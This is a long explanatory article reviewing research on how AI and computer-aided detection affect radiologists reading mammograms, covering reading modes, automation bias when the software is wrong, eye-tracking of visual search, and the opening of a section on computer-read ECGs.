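Emily Conant and colleagues had reported a much larger saving in reading time in 2019 for digital breast tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and builds a stack of thin slices for the reader to scroll through. Twenty-four radiologists read 260 examinations. With concurrent AI, their average AUC rose from 0.795 to 0.852 and their average reading time fell from 64 seconds to 30. A mark that takes the reader straight to the right slice can save a lot of scrolling, which an ordinary mammogram doesn't require.

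In a newer tomosynthesis study, radiologists read so well without AI that they had less room to improve. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reports that 15 American and South Korean radiologists read the examinations of 258 women with an AUC of 0.90 alone and 0.92 with AI.

Reading times from such studies are a poor guide to ordinary screening sessions. In the mammography study that *ESR Essentials* cites, radiologists took 146 seconds per examination without AI and 149 with it, several times as long as in routine Norwegian screening. The gains in accuracy may not carry over to practice either. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes a 2026 Johns Hopkins study in which AI made no significant difference to cancer detection or recall in routine US practice.

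### Direct comparisons

For mammograms, the clearest comparison comes from *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013), which tested ordinary CAD prompts against CAD on request. It measured performance by part of the area under a location ROC curve, which credits readers only for pointing to the right place. The average was 0.57 without CAD, no better with prompts, and 0.62 with CAD on request. This fits the evidence from Oslo that readers look at some cancers and then dismiss them. A rating given on request can help with that kind of error, while a mark only sends readers back to a spot they have already rejected.

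Fierce Healthcare's *CAD on-demand improves reader interpretation* reports that nine radiologists read 200 cases, with a sensitivity of 84% (67 of 80 cancers) when the software prompted them and 91% (73 of 80) when they requested its information. These look more like the software's own figures, since nine readers judging 80 cancers would produce 720 judgements. If so, the software had information on more cancers in the on-request mode, which could explain part of that mode's advantage.

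The evidence comparing second-reader and concurrent modes comes from other kinds of image. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance*, had three radiologists judge 500 breast lesions on ultrasound, first alone and then after seeing the software's opinion. Four weeks later, the radiologists judged 450 of them again with the opinion visible from the start. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed seven studies of lung nodules on chest CT scans. In one of these, Hsu and colleagues (2021) tested both modes with the same six readers. *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*, a randomised trial, timed specialists as they examined ultrasound images of fetal brains.

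| | Measure | Unaided | Second-reader mode | Concurrent mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barinov and colleagues, breast ultrasound | Average AUC of three readers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Hsu's study in Singh and colleagues, chest CT | Sensitivity | 64% | 82% | 80% |
| *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations* | Median time per image | 6 seconds | 11 seconds | 7 seconds |

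In the ultrasound study, all three radiologists performed significantly better than they had unaided when they saw the software's opinion first, but none did when they saw it after their own reading. Barinov and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people who have already made a judgment resist a contrary opinion. They expect the effect to be weaker in detection, where readers mostly add the spots the software marks to their own list. Hsu's nearly equal figures are consistent with that.

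But the ultrasound study is weak evidence. It had only three readers, some of its authors worked for the software's maker, and every reader did the concurrent session last, after seeing all the cases once.

It also shows a drawback of concurrent reading that the AUC does not measure. When the radiologists saw the software's assessment first, any two of them agreed with each other more closely (Kendall's tau of 0.62 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than a single radiologist agreed with his or her own unaided reading four weeks earlier (0.53 to 0.60). The software alone was more accurate than any of them, so leaning towards its assessment improved their readings. In a double-reading programme, however, two readers who rely on the same software no longer give independent opinions and are more likely to miss the same cancer.

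Fogliato (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a similar comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also found the advice less useful. Whether deciding first helps overall depends on how often the software is right when it disagrees with the reader.

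The newest comparison, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), tested a diagnostic language model rather than an image-reading system. Some physicians consulted the model after their own reasoning and others during it. Both groups were more accurate with the model than without it, and the concurrent group did at least as well as the other. However, the two groups consisted of different physicians, which may explain part of the difference between them.

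### Time against a record

Second-reader mode is usually slower than concurrent mode. Singh and colleagues pooled three studies in which second-reader mode added an average of 78 seconds to a chest CT reading, and two in which concurrent mode saved 11 seconds. With so few studies, neither figure is statistically significant. The European guide to thoracic imaging cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster than second-reader mode and only slightly less accurate. In Fogliato's study, however, veterinary radiologists took no longer when they recorded a provisional decision.

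Even a small delay matters in breast screening, because ten more seconds per examination would increase the Norwegian average reading time of 41 seconds by about a quarter.

The extra time in sequential reading allows an independent search and, if the software stores the first opinion before it reveals the marks, provides an unaided judgement on every case. A screening service could use those judgements to count how often readers abandoned a correct decision after seeing the marks, or to follow each reader's unaided sensitivity over the years. The record would have the same flaw as the sequential studies, because readers know that help is coming, but it would be far better than no record. Concurrent reading records only the final opinion, and it may also change the search itself. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that readers with AI fixated slightly less often on mammograms where the AI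 had missed the cancer.

One compromise is to let people read unaided and bring in the AI's result only when it differs from theirs. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the software flagged 12.4% of examinations (1,345) for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. The reviews added about 6% to the workload. A stricter setting would have added 4% and caught 10 of the 11 cancers.

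Showing AI information only when the reader requests it may be another compromise. In July 2025, RSNA reported that the Dutch researcher Jessie Gommers and her colleagues were comparing this approach with showing the information as soon as a case opens.

None of these comparisons shows which mode preserves skill, because none followed readers for months or years and then tested them without the software. Singh and colleagues argue that second-reader mode preserves radiologists' diagnostic skills and that constant concurrent reading may erode them, so they suggest mixing in some second-reader or AI-free sessions. They offer no measurements of skill under either mode. Their argument is plausible, since readers who search alone every day get practice at it. But if they search carelessly because they expect help, second-reader mode may preserve less skill than it appears to.

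## What do readers do when the computer is wrong?

Readers often accept the computer's mistake. In experiments, readers using software missed more of the cancers it had left unmarked than similar readers working without it. Radiologists also accepted an AI's wrong rating about a third of the time or more. The software in these experiments was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic, so the results are good evidence that a computer can mislead readers, but not of how many cancers screening programmes miss because of it.

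### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

The first clear evidence, which surprised the researchers, came from a follow-up to a British trial. In the trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with CAD and once without. CAD made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity. Three software reliability specialists and a psychologist at City University in London wanted to know what readers did when CAD missed a cancer, but the trial included only about 16 such cases. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), they assembled a new set of 60 mammograms, 30 with cancer. CAD had marked the cancer correctly on 10 of those 30, put marks only in the wrong places on 11, and put no marks on 9.

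Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set with CAD. Nobody told them that the software would do much worse than before. They flagged only 52% of the cancers, and the researchers could not tell whether CAD had misled the readers or the cancers were simply hard to see. So the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same mammograms without CAD, and they flagged 68%.

| Share of correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
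|---|---|---|
| Cancers that CAD marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| All normal mammograms | 90% | 86% |

Chance could explain the gaps for correctly marked cancers and normal mammograms, but not the gaps for cancers that CAD missed.

The readers with CAD seem to have been more reluctant to flag anything. Calculated from the averages, their criterion was 0.62, compared with 0.31 for readers without CAD, and their discrimination (d-prime) was 1.3, compared with 1.5. A reader with the unaided group's discrimination and the CAD group's false-alarm rate would have found about 60% of the cancers, so roughly half of the 16-point drop in sensitivity seems to come from a stricter criterion and the rest from poorer discrimination.

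Six experienced readers reviewed the mammograms knowing where each cancer was, and their comments indicate that six of the cancers were probably invisible. Among the remaining cancers, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. Only five of these had no CAD marks, and for them sensitivity was 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

The weak point of the comparison is that the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they realized they needed a second group only after seeing the first group's results. The CAD group was better qualified on paper, with 12 radiologists among its 20 readers, compared with 6 among the other 19.

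Missing a cancer because the software did not mark it is an error of omission. Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways it can happen. The reader may search a mammogram less thoroughly when it has no marks. Or the reader may notice something odd, see that CAD has not marked it, and decide it is harmless, which is a use CAD's designers never intended.

Trusting a mammogram without CAD marks makes sense in ordinary reading. Suppose CAD leaves a quarter of normal mammograms and a tenth of those with cancer unmarked, roughly as in the British trial. If 60 of 10,000 screened women had cancer, about 2,490 mammograms would be unmarked, and 6 of those would show cancer. That is 2.4 per 1,000 unmarked mammograms, compared with 6 per 1,000 overall. In Alberdi's set, however, 9 of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer, so trusting them badly misled the readers.

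Some readers did not notice that CAD's miss rate had changed. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

The readers made these errors although they had been instructed to read the films normally before looking at the CAD output, as in second-reader mode. The result also fits the 2006 reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists flagged unmarked lesions less often even though the lesions were visible.

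### Stronger and weaker readers

If CAD helps readers with some cancers and hinders them with others, the average may show no effect. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial to look for this. They measured the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and the discriminating ability of each of the 50 readers by their sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, also without CAD. A reader who guesses scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The trial's readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

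The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without CAD. The difference between the two probabilities is the effect of CAD at that level of ability and difficulty.

For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised sensitivity to the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or less than one extra cancer per reader. For the six strongest readers, sensitivity to the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), or about two cancers per reader. Without CAD, those six recalled 40% of the harder cancers, so the fall would leave them at about 26%. CAD by itself correctly marked 4 of the 15, or 27%. Povyakalo and colleagues quote an assurance in the product's labelling that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over routine screening mammography".

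The result for the strongest readers rests on some 90 decisions, and CAD seems to have caused errors in about 13 of them. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between strong and weak readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after looking at the results. They identified the six strongest readers from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, and people picked for a good result tend to do a little worse the next time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues dismiss this worry because discriminating ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated among the readers. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), which weakens their defence.

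There is still good reason to expect this pattern, because CAD can only make readers miss cancers they would have found alone, and on hard cases strong readers would find more of those than weak readers.

### Wrong ratings from a supposed AI

Newer software can suggest a rating for the whole examination as well as mark individual spots. Radiologists in many countries grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, whose main categories run from negative and benign through suspicious to highly suggestive of cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the suggested category is wrong.

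Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a newly developed AI, but the researchers had simulated it. According to Sánchez, the researchers made the suggestions for the first 10 mammograms all correct to build the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

The first two columns of figures below give the share of mammograms each group rated correctly. The last two use these to estimate each group's overall accuracy if the AI were wrong on 30% of mammograms (its error rate on the last 40) or on 5%.

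| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall, AI wrong on 30% | Overall, AI wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right, but only about 20% of the time when the AI was wrong. They would have gotten roughly these results by copying the AI's suggestion four times out of five with little regard to the image. Very experienced readers were misled less often, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the AI was wrong.

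These are the most dramatic figures in this literature, but there are three reasons to be cautious about them. First, the radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions. The study compares mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, so nobody knows how often the readers would have misjudged those 12 unaided. If inexperienced readers would have rated 70% correctly on their own, the AI would have made them less accurate if it was wrong 30% of the time and more accurate if it was wrong 5% of the time.

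Another limitation is that the study scored BI-RADS categories, not cancers found. Rating a benign finding as negative changes nothing for the woman, because neither category leads to a recall, but rating a suspicious finding as benign could delay a cancer diagnosis. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does affect detection. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity was 71%, but 39% when the AI had missed the cancer.

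The third is the error rate, since no clinic would use an AI that misjudged 30% of its mammograms. But errors of omission depend on the share of cancers the software misses, which can be much higher than its overall error rate. CAD missed between 27% and 35% of the cancers in each of the British trial's test sets, although those sets included cancers that screening readers had also missed. The calculation for a 5% error rate also assumes that readers would follow the AI no more often than they did in the experiment. Readers might trust a system more if it were nearly always right, and might then be more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

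### The Milan experiment

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan ran a subtler test in 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart. They worked first without help, then with a real AI, and then with the AI plus heatmaps, coloured overlays that highlight the areas the AI relied on for its rating. In both AI sessions, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category on a scale like BI-RADS.

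In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's wrong advice before deciding, and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). In the other half, they decided before seeing the advice, then changed a correct decision to match it in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). Pesapane's team calls these changes anchoring-related revision bias. When the advice came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of readings and the two most experienced in 30.0%. With only two people in each group, the difference may reflect the individuals more than their experience.

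Some of these errors would probably have happened anyway, because adjacent categories are easy to confuse and readers often contradict themselves. In the British trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that the same reader made different decisions on the same mammogram with and without CAD about 28% of the time. CAD no doubt caused some of these differences, but ordinary inconsistency must have caused others. The Milan figure of about a third is therefore best taken as an upper limit on how often the altered advice changed a radiologist's mind.

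In all the experiments with suggested ratings, less experienced readers followed wrong advice more often, whereas Povyakalo found that CAD hindered the strongest readers. Both can be true because the number of cancers readers lose depends on how many they would have found alone and how often the software leads them to dismiss those cancers. Experienced readers seem to find more cancers alone and to be misled less often, so they could lose either more or fewer than less experienced readers.

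### Single and double reading

If the computer suggests too low a rating for a mammogram, the radiologist can miss a cancer, which is an error of omission. If the suggested rating is too high, the radiologist can recall a healthy woman needlessly, which is an error of commission. Doctors can make both kinds of error when an ECG machine prints a wrong diagnosis.

Double reading protects much better against errors of commission than against errors of omission. An arbitration panel can clear a healthy woman whom a misled reader has flagged, but it never sees a cancer that both readers have passed as normal.

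In an Australian simulation published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, automation bias made pathways with several readers worse but improved the performance of single readers. An extreme case may help to explain why. Suppose a reader finds 80% of cancers alone and an AI finds 85%. A single reader who always follows the AI improves from 80% to 85%. Two readers whose misses are independent would together flag 96%, since each catches 80% of what the other misses. If both always follow the AI, together they flag only 85%.

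Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so double reading gains less than this, and nobody follows the software every time. But the reasoning still holds in less extreme cases. Following an AI helps a reader who is less accurate than the AI, and it does the most harm where the reader is supposed to give an independent opinion. To calculate these effects, a simulation must assume how often readers defer to the AI.

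### Following bad advice and losing skill

These findings don't show that software makes people worse at reading. Dratsch's radiologists accepted wrong ratings from a system after using it for only ten mammograms, too short a time for anyone's skill to fade. The inexperienced radiologists, who had the least skill to lose, deferred to it most. A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating from the software may still read as well as ever without it.

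The experiments could not have detected lasting change in the readers. The Milan radiologists did their unaided reading first and never repeated it after the sessions with AI. Alberdi's two groups of readers each read the set only once.

Automation bias could still make readers less skilled if repeatedly deferring to software means they stop practising the judgement they would need without it.

### Remedies

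The Milan team tested heatmaps as a remedy. When radiologists saw wrong advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of readings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they decided first, they abandoned a correct decision after seeing wrong advice in 33.9% of readings without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. On mammograms whose AI advice the researchers had not altered, accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

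That is a large improvement, but the heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and had some experience of the AI's mistakes, so some of the gain may come from that experience. The reduction also looks smaller after statistical adjustment, with an odds ratio of 0.56 for following wrong advice seen first, compared with 0.38 from the raw counts. Even with the heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong advice about one time in six.

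*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* supports the idea that explanations help, but only four radiologists took part, judging 200 cropped images of suspicious lesions as benign or malignant. Better performance with AI explanations does not by itself show that readers had become better at rejecting the AI's errors.

Another approach is for the AI to indicate when it is unreliable. Researchers including Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, presented such a system at a radiology conference in 2026. It sorts mammograms into those where readers can trust a positive result, those where they can trust a negative one, and uncertain cases, where it suggests they rely on their own judgement. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026)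 reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

The gain in sensitivity was large, but specificity and AUC did not differ significantly, so part of the gain may come from readers flagging mammograms more readily. The test set was also very different from ordinary screening. Without AI, only 66.4% of the mammograms that readers passed as normal were normal, whereas in a population where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, that figure would be above 99% even for a poor reader. The reported results do not show how often readers followed wrong advice. A reader could reach 95% sensitivity by deferring to the AI more, if the reader judged correctly when to trust it. Bahl called for larger studies and more diverse groups of women.

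Researchers have also made proposals that these experiments did not test. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability behind each AI suggestion, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. He also told AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) that radiologists could use his results to be more critical of AI. Pesapane's team recommends training on how AI typically fails and teaching with cases where readers and the AI disagreed.

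The Milan team also recommends that radiologists read each mammogram and record their impression before they see the AI's advice. Fogliato's results with veterinary radiologists support this recommendation, but the Milan experiment gives little reason to expect much protection from it. Its radiologists followed wrong advice in 33.9% of readings when they had already made their own decision, only about two percentage points less often than when they saw the advice first.

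## How do computer marks change where radiologists look?

With computer marks on the screen, readers search less of the breast and look longer at suspicious places. This helps when the computer is right. When the computer misses cancers, readers find far fewer of them than they do when reading alone. Their eye movements change only a little, so a less thorough search probably explains only part of the drop in detection.

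### What an eye tracker records

When people look at an image, their eyes jump from spot to spot and pause briefly at each one. They take in detail during these pauses, called fixations, and an eye tracker records where the fixations fall. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a small eye tracker in front of the screen that shines two infrared lights at the reader's eyes. A camera captures the reflections, and software uses them to calculate where on the screen the reader is looking.

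In her doctoral thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers (2026) uses three measures based on fixations. Coverage is the share of the breast that the reader looked at directly. The software counts everything within about 3 cm of a fixation, measured on the screen, as looked at. Time to first fixation is how long the reader takes to first look at the cancer. Lesion fixation time is the total time the reader's eyes rest on the cancer.

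The tracker can also show whether a reader who missed a cancer ever looked at it. If the reader's eyes never landed on or near the cancer, the miss is a search error. If they rested there for up to one second in total, it is a recognition error, meaning the reader presumably noticed nothing wrong. If they rested there for longer, it is a decision error, meaning the reader presumably noticed something and judged it harmless.

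The one-second limit is a convention. An eye tracker cannot measure what a reader noticed, and a reader might look towards a tumour for three seconds while thinking about the tissue beside it.

### Less searching with CAD

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tracked the eye movements of 47 volunteers without medical expertise as they searched for targets. Those with CAD looked at less of the search area than those without it. Gommers also cites an experiment by Klein and colleagues, in which CAD improved people's performance even though they moved their eyes less and finished sooner.

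Experienced radiologists tend to look at less of an image than beginners and still read it better, so a smaller search area is not always worse. Among the 12 radiologists whom Gommers tested, coverage without AI ranged from 7.0% to 18.1% of the breast, and higher coverage did not mean higher accuracy. The radiologist with the highest coverage had an AUC of 0.95, and one who covered 7.3% had an AUC of 0.96. A smaller search does harm when the skipped part contains a cancer. CAD users who look mainly at the marked places will skip a cancer that CAD has not marked.

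### Twelve Dutch radiologists with an accurate AI

The CAD experiment used volunteers who were not radiologists and an older generation of software. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested 12 Dutch screening radiologists with a current commercial AI in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). The radiologists read 150 mammograms, 75 of them with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least 52 days later. In the AI session, the screen showed the AI's risk category, from low to very high, when a radiologist opened an examination. The radiologist could then click a button to see the marks and their scores.

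With AI, the average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and every radiologist either improved or stayed the same. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%. Either change alone could be due to chance, but because both measures rose, d-prime rose too, from about 2.1 to 2.5. The radiologists took about 30 seconds per mammogram in both sessions.

With AI, the radiologists used those 30 seconds differently. Their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and coverage fell for ten of the 12 radiologists. On the mammograms with cancer, they looked at the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. They spent less time on examinations that the AI rated low-risk (20 seconds instead of 25) and more on those it rated medium-high (47 instead of 37).

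The AI did not lead the radiologists to the cancers any faster. They first looked at the cancer after 3.4 seconds without AI and 3.8 seconds with it, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes sense because the marks were hidden until the radiologist clicked. Gommers and colleagues think the radiologists began with their usual search and turned to the marked places only after that. Coverage was 7.5% before the click and 4.7% after it.

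The eye tracker also showed which kinds of misses the AI prevented. The table's counts for each type are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, in 900 readings | 165 | 115 |
| Search errors (never looked at) | 12.7%, about 21 | 8.7%, about 10 |
| Recognition errors (looked at for up to a second) | 30.1%, about 50 | 20.5%, about 24 |
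| Decision errors (looked at for longer) | 57.2%, about 94 | 70.8%, about 81 |

Without AI, the radiologists had looked at seven of every eight cancers they missed. Marks that only show a reader where to look therefore address the rarest kind of miss, which may be one reason CAD helped American radiologists so little. With AI, search and recognition errors fell by about half, while decision errors fell by only about 14%.

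The larger share of decision errors with AI does not mean that the radiologists' judgement got worse. A reader who clicks on a mark usually looks at it for more than a second, so a cancer that is clicked on and then dismissed will almost always count as a decision error. The differences between the shares could also be due to chance.

The radiologists had also read these 150 examinations three times in an earlier experiment on the order of mammograms, which supplied the readings without AI. The AI session was therefore at least their fourth reading of each case. They never learned which women had cancer, and Gommers and colleagues cite research that found no important memory effect, but familiarity could still account for some of the improvement.

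The AI made very few mistakes on this test set. On its own it had an AUC of 0.99, higher than the radiologists' AUC with its help. It rated none of the 75 cancers low-risk and only four intermediate. On those four, the radiologists' correct recalls fell from 22 of 48 readings without the AI to 19 of 48 with it.

One mammogram accounts for that fall. It showed a poorly defined mass in the left breast of a 50-year-old woman, and the AI rated it intermediate. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI, and four with it. The AI also misled radiologists about a 59-year-old woman without cancer, whose mammogram it rated medium-high. Six radiologists recalled her without AI, and ten with it. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the AI's mistakes could influence radiologists even in this favourable study.

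### Ten British readers with an AI that was often wrong

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose 60 mammograms that included many mistakes by a commercial AI. The AI marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal mammograms. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read all 60 mammograms without the AI, then read them again with it six weeks later.

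On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers without the AI but only five or six with it. Dratsch's study could not measure such a loss because it had no unaided readings.

On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader wrongly flagged 11 of these mammograms without AI and eight or nine with it.

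Surprisingly, false marks seemed to make readers less likely to raise a false alarm, possibly because many of the marks had low scores. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI placed two marks with scores of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Readers who were worried about a spot may have found such low scores reassuring.

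Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to flag anything in the second session. They flagged fewer cancers that the AI had missed and fewer normal mammograms that it had marked, as would happen under a stricter criterion. The second session always came after the first, and no comparison group read the mammograms twice without AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading. Memory probably does not explain why readers flagged fewer of the cancers, though, because those who remembered a suspicious case should have found it more easily the second time.

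### Small changes in gaze

On the cancers that the AI had missed, Taib's readers made slightly fewer fixations per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). Over a 25-second reading, that is a difference of less than one fixation.

Their average fixation also fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts of the study disagree about where this happened. AuntMinnie reports that it happened on the cancers the AI had missed. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, also writes that readers spent less time looking at those cases and that their visual search "contracted".

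Taib and colleagues report, in both their conference abstract and their full paper, that the shorter fixations occurred on the AI's false alarms. In a passage from the full paper quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, they interpret the change as a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. On the missed cancers, then, only the rate of fixations fell. Pesapane's word "contracted" is too strong for a drop of 6%.

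Taib and colleagues believe that readers searched less when the AI had not marked the right area and therefore overlooked cancers. This could be true of some cancers, but a 6% drop in fixations is a weak explanation for missing nearly half of the cancers that readers had found without the AI. The fixation rate covers the whole examination, so it does not show whether readers looked at the cancer. Some readers may instead have dismissed a suspicious spot because it was unmarked, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested of CAD users, which would not necessarily change where they looked. This is plausible because most of the cancers that radiologists missed in Gommers's study were ones they had looked at for more than a second.

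According to Hall, Taib's readers did not change their gaze when the AI was right. Gommers's radiologists looked longer at cancers, most of which the AI had rated correctly. But the two studies measured different things. A reader who returns to a marked cancer several times spends longer on it in total, even if each fixation is no longer than usual.

In Gommers's earlier experiment, radiologists made a median of 52 fixations in about 28 seconds, roughly four times the rate Taib's team recorded. The teams must also have counted fixations differently, so comparing their raw figures makes little sense.

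### Why both results can be true

Radiologists in Gommers's study read better with AI, while readers in Taib's study missed cancers because of it. The two AIs differed greatly in accuracy, however. In Gommers's Dutch test set, the AI rated 71 of the 75 cancers medium-high or very high, so following it was a good strategy. In Taib's British test set, following the AI was a poor strategy because it missed 35% of the cancers and wrongly marked 70% of the normal mammograms.

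A newer experiment in Gommers's thesis found both effects in the same readers. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in three ways: without AI, with the risk category shown first and the marks on request, and with everything visible from the start. The researchers deliberately included cases that the AI scored badly, either a cancer below 43 out of 100 or a normal mammogram at 43 or above.

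| Average AUC | Without AI | Marks on request | Everything shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI scored well | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Cases the AI scored badly | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |

The AUCs in the second row are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. These cases were cancers that the AI rated as harmless and normal mammograms that it rated as suspicious, and they evidently looked that way to the radiologists too. Even without AI, the radiologists usually gave the normal mammogram a higher rating than the cancer, and the AI's scores made them do so more often.

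Gommers had hoped that showing the marks only on request would help radiologists keep their own way of searching and make them less likely to follow the AI's mistakes. This experiment gives little support for this, because the radiologists did about equally badly on the difficult cases in both arrangements. Seven of the nine still preferred to have the marks on request.

How much an AI helps depends on what share of cancers it misses. Radiologists in Gommers's study found about 6 percentage points more of the cancers that the AI rated very high-risk, and readers in Taib's study found 32 points fewer of the cancers that their AI missed. If both figures held in the same clinic, the gains and losses would balance when the AI missed about 16% of the cancers. This is only a rough guide, because it combines different readers, software and cancers of different difficulty, and ignores false alarms.

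Jeremy Wolfe, a co-author of the 2012 CAD experiment, pointed out that Gommers's AI did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. He wrote that they "could have had more faith" in it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. With Taib's test set, however, more faith would have led readers to miss more cancers.

A radiologist reading a single mammogram cannot tell which situation applies. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on Taib's study, therefore wants each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of its own cases. A software update to the AI or the mammography machine could make the AI less accurate, and radiologists used to a good system might not notice.

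### What happens to the search after years of AI

Neither study shows how people search without AI once they have come to rely on it. In both, participants read without AI first, then with it, and were not asked to read without it again. The Dutch radiologists had practised with the AI on 10 to 20 examinations for the study, and Taib's readers had little experience with AI.

Measuring a radiologist's search in her first week with AI doesn't show how she will search without it after years of use. Suppose she covers 11% of the breast before AI arrives and 9.5% with it, and after three years of daily use the AI is unavailable one morning. She may go back to covering 11%, or she may still cover 9.5% out of habit, now without any marks to direct her to the cancers outside her usual path. Research on how nodule reporting changed after an AI was withdrawn comes closer to answering this question.

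Radiologists could also search differently in ordinary screening than in these experiments. Half of the Dutch cases and two-thirds of the British ones contained cancer, and the Dutch radiologists knew that cancers were unusually common in their set. In a clinic, a mammogram without marks is almost always normal, so a radiologist who sees thousands of them a year has good reason to search them less carefully, and she will rarely find out when she has missed a cancer.

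## What have decades of computer-read ECGs done to doctors' ECG reading?

Doctors have had printed diagnoses on ECGs for decades, so if routine computer help erodes skill, the effect ought to have appeared in ECG reading first, but the evidence is thin. Wrong printouts do mislead doctors, and some patients have taken drugs they did not need because nobody corrected the computer's diagnosis. Doctors also make many mistakes when they read ECGs alone. But none of the main studies of ECG skill compares doctors who trained with printouts to doctors who trained without them, so these mistakes may come from poor teaching and have little to do with the computer.

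### From voltage to printed diagnosis

To record an ECG, a nurse or technician sticks ten electrodes on the limbs and chest, and the machine combines the voltages they pick up into 12 traces, called leads, which show the heart from different angles. Each normal beat begins with a small bump, the P wave, as the electrical signal crosses the upper chambers. A tall spike, the QRS complex, follows as the lower chambers contract, then a broader bump, the T wave, as they recover.

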